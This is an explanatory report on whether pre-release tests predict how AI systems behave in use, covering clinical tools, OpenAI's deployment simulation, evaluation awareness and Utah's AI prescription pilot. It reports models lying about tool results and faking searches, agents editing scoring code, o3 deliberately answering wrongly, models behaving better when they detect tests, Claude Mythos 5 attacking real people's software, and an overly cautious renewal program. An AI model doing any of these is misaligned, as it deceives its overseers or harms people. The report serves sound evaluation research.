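The Shell's effect carried over to the live consultations but was smaller. It cut the share of out-of-scope notes by about 77 per cent in the simulated consultations and 56 per cent in the live ones. *Hardening The Shell*, a post by Khalil on the company's blog, reports a larger shadow run in which the share of notes without invented content rose from 34 to over 86 per cent. The post gives inconsistent figures for the number of consultations, so it adds little evidence.

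All these results come from the company that sells the product. They also depend on automated checks for unsupported statements. The Shell is designed to remove such statements, so if it and the checks miss the same ones, it will look better than it is. The rates don't measure harm either. One flagged passage, for example, was a standard warning to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not given. Clinicians must also review each note before filing it, though the MHRA warns that they may look less closely as they come to trust the software.

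### When the right answers change

The insurer's formula also fails if the correct output for a given input changes. Suppose the insurer changes its rules so that 5 per cent of routine claims, all of which the program had been deciding correctly, now have a different right answer. The program's error rate on routine claims rises from 1 to 6 per cent, and its error rate in the field rises from 5.5 to 8 per cent. The claims look the same and come in the same proportions, so reweighting still gives 5.5 per cent.

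Field inputs alone cannot show whether cases with the same recorded characteristics have the same outcomes in both settings. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) calls the assumption that they do "untestable" and proposes recalculating the model's performance under a range of departures from it. For a yes-or-no outcome, analysts multiply the odds of the outcome in each group by some factor. For example, if 10 per cent of a group of patients had a disease in the test, doubling the odds raises the figure to 18 per cent, and a model that clears everyone in the group is wrong nearly twice as often. Analysts choose the range of factors by asking how common the disease could plausibly be in the field. If the model's performance is acceptable across the whole range, the assumption matters less. Otherwise, someone needs to check a sample of field cases.

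### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells hospital record systems, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The company developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

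In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients, which found that at the usual alert settings the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies, covering 922,754 cases, and found an AUROC of 0.65.

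In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. The researchers considered that definition imprecise and used a different one for when sepsis begins. The model had therefore been predicting a different outcome from the one that mattered to doctors, and adjusting for the mix of patients could not have corrected this.

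Patient mix probably mattered too. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. If Epic had published results for each of these groups, hospitals could have anticipated part of the drop. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

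Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. All four sites had tuned the new version, so the study can't show how it performs without tuning. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up about 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

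The model's ability to rank patients by risk carried over better than its alert threshold. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, at 37. If a hospital like Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss more than the expected 40 per cent of cases. Even with the right local thresholds, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

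The choice of measure also makes a large difference. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when it counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when it counted every score the model produced. By the latter count, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital needs this figure to estimate how often its nurses will respond to false alarms, and can't get it from the AUROC for whole stays.

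By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### An eye-screening program that held up

Google's program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, did much better. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that in the company's 2016 study, the program caught more than 96 per cent of the cases that needed referral (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled out more than 93 per cent of those that did not (its specificity).

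The program has since screened more than 600,000 patients in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients and found a sensitivity of 97.0 per cent and a specificity of 96.4 per cent for severe or worse disease. The program graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so Brant and colleagues count no clinically important misses.

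The match is less exact than it looks from the numbers, because the 2016 study also counted milder disease, and several of the researchers in India worked for Google. But the sample came from patients the program had screened, so the result needed no reweighting. It also required checking less than 1 per cent of them.

Results for another program for the same disease did not carry over as well. The Singapore Eye Research Institute developed it on hospital images, which specialists took with fixed cameras after dilating the patients' pupils. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested it on images that field workers in India took in people's homes, with handheld cameras and without dilating the pupils. The program found only 63 per cent of the cases that needed referral. The cameras, the pupil dilation and the photographers all changed, so the study can't separate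 their effects. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several programs in India and found sensitivities from 59.7 to 97.7 per cent, so a clinic there can't rely on Google's result when it buys another company's program.

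## How well do tests predict a language model's behaviour in use?

An insurer can sort next month's claims into routine and complex ones and reweight its test results to match. A chatbot developer can't do this with conversations, but it usually has records of what people asked its previous model. OpenAI has used such records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then checked the forecasts against the model's behaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. All of them worked at OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the main study because the conversations are private.

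### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
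4. Add whatever the audit finds to the list of tracked misbehaviour. Then fix the instructions for the grader, a language model that labels each reply, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Fixing the grader's instructions in advance stops the developer from redefining misbehaviour after seeing the outcomes, but it does not make the grader accurate. A grader that misses half of a model's lies before release will miss about half of them afterwards too, so the forecast can match the later count even though both are about half the true rate.

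The study covers four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and about 1.3 million conversations. The researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by running each model on its predecessor's conversations. The grader checked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the same models behave inside another company's product.

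The team made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. The main results use the April forecasts. People had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks by 20 April, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often models would show particular behaviours in use had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. Across 60 forecasts (20 kinds of behaviour for each of three models), the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the rate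 is high or low. Someone who knew only which kinds of misbehaviour are common would also get a high correlation, because the rates differ so much. GPT-5.4, for example, stated made-up facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content.

Some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
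| Lying about tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The method did best in the first row, where it predicted that one kind of lying would triple. Its worst error is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. Anyone who compared it with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected calculator hacking to become less common, but the rate tripled.

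A fairer test of deployment simulation is whether it predicts better than methods that take less work. OpenAI already had a set of "challenging prompts" from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and it reports the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Both methods covered nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54 per cent). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed any prompt, so the results showed no change from which to predict a direction. Without those three cases, deployment simulation was right in nine of ten and the challenging prompts in seven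 of ten. Over all 27 cases, including those where the rate changed less, deployment simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation had no overall advantage over the simplest forecast, that nothing would change. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, but its average score was slightly worse, partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many respects. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. Its advantage on larger changes is useful because developers most need a forecast when behaviour is about to change, but they can't tell beforehand which behaviours will change. OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors also make it hard to know whether a predicted jump is real or comes from the simulation.

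The forecasts that OpenAI registered before the release give the method less support. They were more accurate than estimates from the challenging prompts for seven of nine kinds of content, which could be chance (p = 0.13), and no more accurate than the no-change forecast. The April forecasts at first appeared more accurate than the prompt-based estimates for eight of nine kinds, but the team then found a mistake in how it had calculated those estimates. Correcting it reduced the count to six (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

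### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation differs from the live service. To separate the two, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on real GPT-5.4 conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the model's actual rates, so any gap in this self-replay comes from the simulation. The total error is the product of two ratios:

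forecast ÷ actual = (forecast ÷ self-replay) × (self-replay ÷ actual)

The first ratio measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations in place of GPT-5.4's, and the second measures the effect of the simulated environment. The two ratios can partly cancel if one is too high and the other too low.

Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened because they generated replies with different software from the live service, which they say they have since fixed. If so, later forecasts should be better. But a self-replay requires conversations with the released model, so researchers can use it to diagnose a bad forecast only after people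 have started using the model.

The small effect of changed conversations may not last either. The four models came out within seven months of each other and did broadly similar things for similar users. Even so, a typical rate varied more from week to week during one model's release than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed its instructions to the models during these periods, so users were not the only cause of the variation. The check on GPT-5.4 covered only its second and third weeks of use, and a forecast that was right for those weeks could be wrong a few months later.

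### What a replay leaves out

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Sample size limits any clean test record in the same way. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting the rates, but haven't yet tested this.

There is little evidence that the audit can find new kinds of failure. It would have found calculator hacking, which GPT-5.1 introduced, before that model's release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when it ran the audit. It was also the only new kind of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) that the team knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found nothing new. The team concluded that no new kind of misalignment was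 occurring more than about 3 times in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

New abilities are a harder problem than rare failures, because a larger sample doesn't help. Old conversations contain the requests that people thought worth making to the old model, so if the new model can manage a week-long project, few of those conversations will include a request for one. The simulation also generates only one reply, so it can't show how a user responds or what the model does next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were for chatbots.

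An agent, a model that acts through tools, may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each call depends on the state of files and websites at that moment. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. It gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had them all, about the rate expected from guessing.

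A session can look real to another model and still give the wrong failure rates. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and the failure rates matched the real ones roughly within the margin of error. This tested only the environment. A new agent that takes a different route through a task will need tool responses that the old session doesn't contain.

### Forecasts from public conversations

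Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers shared them in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

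*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 with the rates in real use. Replaying WildChat messages also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the right rate, even though people wrote those messages before the behaviour existed. A replay can therefore reveal a fault in a new model that is absent from the old conversations.

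Tests using WildChat conversations were least accurate for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the rest. This ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misalignment, six of which are in the tool-related group, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a greeting.

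Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. The grader uses that reasoning to judge, for example, whether the model knew it was stating something false. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

A public collection also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool Anthropic built to test for serious misconduct in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because everyday faults predict serious ones or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults too. If the second explanation is right, the agreement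 is no evidence about serious misconduct. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A different judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI.

### Answer formats and surrounding software

Most published safety scores come from a bare model that receives a question and returns an answer. In products, the model often works inside a scaffold, software that splits up tasks, calls the model several times or connects it to tools. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scores stay the same inside a scaffold. Gringras gave six models the same four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored answers in all.

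Two of the scaffolds lowered measured safety by an average of only 0.8 percentage points each. One had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other used several model instances together. The third, called map-reduce, split a question into parts, sent them to separate "workers" and combined their answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

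The main suspected cause is the format of the question. When the software split up multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, so the workers treated the questions as open-ended. The final step then had to turn their answers back into a choice. In a separate experiment, Gringras compared the two formats without any scaffold. Open-ended answers scored 19.6 points higher than multiple choice on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias. On a general-knowledge test, included for comparison, they scored 9.2 points lower. A scaffold that gave every worker the whole question barely changed the results within either format.

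Each of these gaps may come partly from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The gaps therefore don't show that a model is safer when it answers freely. Replacing the language-model judge with a keyword search for refusals would have changed four of the study's five exploratory findings and reversed some of them.

The averages also combine changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Subtracting the average 7.3 points from a direct score would be too small a correction for Opus and in the wrong direction for Llama. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration they intend to use, and that a single combined safety score is too unreliable to base a release decision on.

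The study measured bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and unnecessary refusals, so it doesn't show how scaffolds affect dangerous actions by agents. Opus 4.6 helped write the testing software and was also one of the six models tested, though the map-reduce result held when Gringras excluded that model. The models date from February 2026, and newer ones may respond differently when the list of options is missing.

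An agent's test score can mislead even when the configuration is right. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite research in which software maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-Bench, a code-repair test. They also read the logs of an airline customer service benchmark and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had understated agents' reliability by nearly 50 per cent. Some agents passed tests by finding the answers online or changing the code that scored them. A test record that contains only scores gives the next user no way to check for these problems.

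### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is the ability or tendency to recognise tests, and researchers measure it in several ways that give very different figures. Williams and colleagues used three of them on GPT-5.2. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also ran two searches of the original model's reasoning, one for statements that someone was testing its alignment and one for any thoughts about graders or oversight.

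| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning mentions graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

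GPT-5.2 could identify almost every ordinary test when asked, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. That doesn't mean it was thinking about being tested while it worked. On the mathematics questions, it almost never mentioned a grader, although it could nearly always tell they were a test.

The averages for scheming can also mislead, because nearly all of the 26.8 per cent comes from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation. The model mentioned an alignment test 43.7 per cent of the time in that test and never in several of the others.

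Simulated use looked almost the same as real use on all three measures, which strongly supports replaying real conversations. But a replay contains mostly ordinary requests. To find out whether a model would sabotage its overseers, testers have to invent a situation in which it could, and models recognise these invented situations most easily as tests.

Newer models seem to consider more often whether they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its pre-release testing. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure can't be compared with GPT-5.2's rates to measure a trend, because it comes from a single test and measures how often the model considered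 the possibility, not how often it concluded that it was being evaluated.

Any count that relies on written reasoning can also miss a model that recognises a test without writing that down. This problem may grow, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some are weakening faster than they expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as a limitation of its own safety argument, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

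### Acting differently because of it

If a model recognises a test but behaves as it would have anyway, its awareness doesn't distort the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this "evaluation invariance". Anthropic asks for it in its document on how Claude should behave, which says Claude may point out that it might be in a test but should act as though the consequences may be real.

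The difference matters a great deal for how much a good result proves. Suppose a test catches an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and acceptable models always pass. A pass then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe tenfold. Now suppose that the unsafe model recognises the test in 96 per cent of runs:

| What the unsafe model does when it recognises the test | Its chance of passing | What a pass does to the odds that a model is unsafe |
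|---|---|---|
| Behaves as usual | 10% | Cuts them tenfold |
| Behaves well in half of those runs | 53% | Roughly halves them |
| Always behaves well | 96% | Cuts them by less than 4% |

The model recognises the test at the same rate in all three rows, so that rate alone isn't enough to judge how far to trust a pass. Repeating the test adds little evidence if the same sign reveals every time that it is a test.

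There is much less evidence on this second question. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. Models like these look safer in tests they recognise than they are in use, where they suspect a test much less often. The experiments predate current models, which may behave more or less consistently between tests and use.

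Other evidence is less direct. Williams and colleagues had a model read GPT-5.2's reasoning and judge whether thoughts about a test had influenced its decisions. The judging model found such influence more often in alignment tests than in simulated use. Anthropic studied Claude Mythos 5.2 with interpretability tools, which try to read what a model is representing as it works. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, a judge connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. The 43 per cent could include both cases where the model became more cautious and cases where it took the task less seriously.

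The same uncertainty makes improvements in test results hard to trust. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found that models newer than Claude Mythos 5 behaved better in tests, but they disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but much of it may not if the models behaved better because they were aware of being tested.

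Awareness of being tested can also lower a score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case where OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some wrongly. In a test for dangerous skills, a low score is reassuring, so deliberate failure makes a model look safer, just as good behaviour does in a test of conduct.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to models for this reason, including to their internal workings. They could then try Hobbhahn's experiment on the model they are assessing and check whether a good result holds when the model no longer identifies its situation as a possible test.

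In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. A model that wrongly takes real people for simulated ones in a test can make the same mistake after release. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply of real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers reran the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though to a lesser degree.

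## What changes when human reviewers step back?

If doctors correct a program's mistakes during a pilot, a record without harm is evidence about the program and the doctors together, but the developer usually plans to run the program without the doctors afterward.

### Errors made, caught and missed

Suppose a program makes e errors per 1,000 cases and its reviewers catch a share c of them. The number that get through is e × (1 − c). Without review, c is zero and all e errors get through, so removing the reviewers multiplies the errors that reach people by 1/(1 − c). Three invented programs show how much this can vary:

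| Program | Errors per 1,000 cases | Share reviewers catch | Errors that get through with review | Errors that get through without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 90% | 2 | 20 |
| C | 200 | 99% | 2 | 200 |

The three programs look equally good by the number of errors that reach people during the pilot, but once the reviewers leave, C passes on 50 times as many errors as A.

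The harm that remains also depends on how bad each error is, and reviewers may be best at catching the worst ones. Suppose two of program B's 20 errors are dangerous, and reviewers catch both, along with 16 of the 18 minor ones. The pilot then records no dangerous errors, but in the field, without reviewers, there are two in every 1,000 cases.

A log of corrections contains only the errors that reviewers caught, so it doesn't show how many the program made. If reviewers correct 18 cases in 1,000, the program could have made 20 errors if they catch 90 per cent, or 36 if they catch half. A developer can estimate the share they catch by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find, or by having two people check the same cases separately. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors,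 so it is reasonable to estimate that the second found half of all the errors. That would put the total at 30, and the two reviewers together found 25. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

Reviewers also make mistakes, such as overruling a correct answer. If they do this often enough, removing them could reduce harm, but a developer needs evidence on all of these quantities to know whether it would.

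### Utah's rules for prescription renewals

Utah's regulatory sandbox lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label or pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent blood tests. The program also checks a prescription database, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a controlled substance.

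Press accounts disagree about when doctors stop checking its decisions. The original rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft":

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before it goes to the pharmacy |
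| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Medical Economics (2026) instead reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10 per cent of cases, which is closer to the agreement's phase three. The sources may differ on the 250 because the rules changed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately, and only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval.

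The change makes the evidence considerably better. The program covers 191 drugs, so 250 patients with one prescription each would have averaged 1.3 cases per drug. A good result based mostly on vitamins and allergy tablets would have allowed the program to renew blood thinners without prior review. Counting by group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since drugs within a group also differ.

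Reviewers still give patients some protection in phase two. A doctor who spots a mistake the next day can stop a patient from taking most of a 90-day supply, but after a month the patient may have already taken a third of it. The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews.

In phase three, most protection has to come from pharmacists and patients, who can still ask for a doctor, and from the program itself, which is still supposed to pass on difficult cases. The monthly sample catches few errors directly. If the program handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets 20 wrong, a 10 per cent sample will contain about two of those errors. The sample can measure the error rate, but only slowly, because four errors in one month's sample could mean that the rate has doubled or could be chance.

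The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the program, but does not set a required score. Utah has since set more specific terms for a pilot in which AI treats acne. Two independent doctors must approve each prescription at first. The company can apply for lighter review only after at least 95 per cent agreement across hundreds of cases, with no missed "hard stops" (rules that block a prescription outright).

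### What agreement between doctors and the program shows

Doctronic's first results, covering five months, came out in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports that the program recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. In the other 9 per cent, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases.

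Both figures describe the same renewals, and the acne pilot's pass mark of 95 per cent lies between them. The higher figure comes from a procedure that could only raise the score, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first doctor doubted. Both doctors doubted 3 per cent of cases, and the second overruled the first in another 6 per cent. If second reviewers doubt as many cases overall as first reviewers do, the second doctor would also have doubted some of the cases the first approved, equal to about 6 per cent of all cases. By this rough calculation, both doctors would have approved only about 85 per cent.

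A request for more information doesn't mean the program was wrong, so 85 per cent would understate its accuracy. But it is the figure that most closely matches a rule requiring two doctors to approve.

Agreement can also be high because most requests should be approved. The results provide some evidence against that explanation. When the program declined to renew for clinical reasons, doctors thought it was right in 69 per cent of cases and "overly cautious" in 31 per cent. If those shares hold for all the cases it declined, doctors would have approved about 74 per cent of all requests (0.72 × 91 + 0.28 × 31). A program that approved everything would therefore have matched the doctors 74 per cent of the time, so Doctronic's 91 per cent suggests that its screening separates easier cases from harder ones.

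The comparison still depends on the doctors' judgements, and there are several reasons to expect these to favour the program. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs high agreement to advance. That doesn't show that the reviewers were biased, but an outsider can't tell from the agreement rate whether the program is good or the reviewers are lenient.

The agreement also has doctors review the program's decision without requiring them to record their own first. People who see an answer tend to accept it. Suppose that doctors working alone would question 15 per cent of the program's renewals, but accept 40 per cent of those once they see the program's answer. They then question 9 per cent, and the agreement rate is 91 per cent, the same as in the pilot. A company could measure this effect by hiding the program's answer from doctors in a random sample of cases.

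Even a doctor who judges independently will miss a problem that is absent from the available information. The second reviewers decided whether a renewal was appropriate based on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a recent kidney problem, both the AI and the doctor may approve a drug the patient should no longer take, and the record counts this as agreement. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The critique notes that public documents do not show that the program has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on the program's list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, need blood tests for safe use.

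Clinicians also renew many prescriptions with incomplete information. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring the pilot to have access to patients' existing health records, and weighed the advantages against the information that clinicians nationwide routinely have when they renew a prescription. This is a fair standard for deciding whether the program is worse than ordinary care. But if the AI system and the clinician lack the same information, their agreement doesn't show how often either is wrong.

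Doctors also disagree with each other over renewals, so some disagreement with the program is unavoidable. Fierce Healthcare describes the pilot's results as reflecting the disagreement expected between reviewers, and notes that the second doctor usually disagreed with the first one's request for more information. But a program that agreed with doctors as often as they agree with each other might still be less safe, because it might differ from them mostly by missing dangerous drug interactions, while they may differ mostly over whether to ask for a blood test first.

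Patient outcomes could settle some of these questions if the pilot recorded whether patients went to hospital, had side effects or stopped taking their medicine, and compared them with similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions. The agreement requires Doctronic to report complaints and any bad outcomes it learns of, which is a much weaker check because a patient who falls ill may never tell the company. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* described most outcome measures as scheduled for later phases. If the state starts measuring outcomes only as review is withdrawn, it will have no figures from the fully reviewed period for comparison.

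The early safety reports were mildly reassuring. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident to the state, and in its own analyses Doctronic rated the disagreements between its program and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. An outside red team found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the state judged that the safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users.

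### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. Their main clinical argument was that a refill requires a new assessment, because the dose may need adjusting, the medicine may interact with other drugs the patient now takes, or it may have stopped working. Patients who keep renewing without one could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

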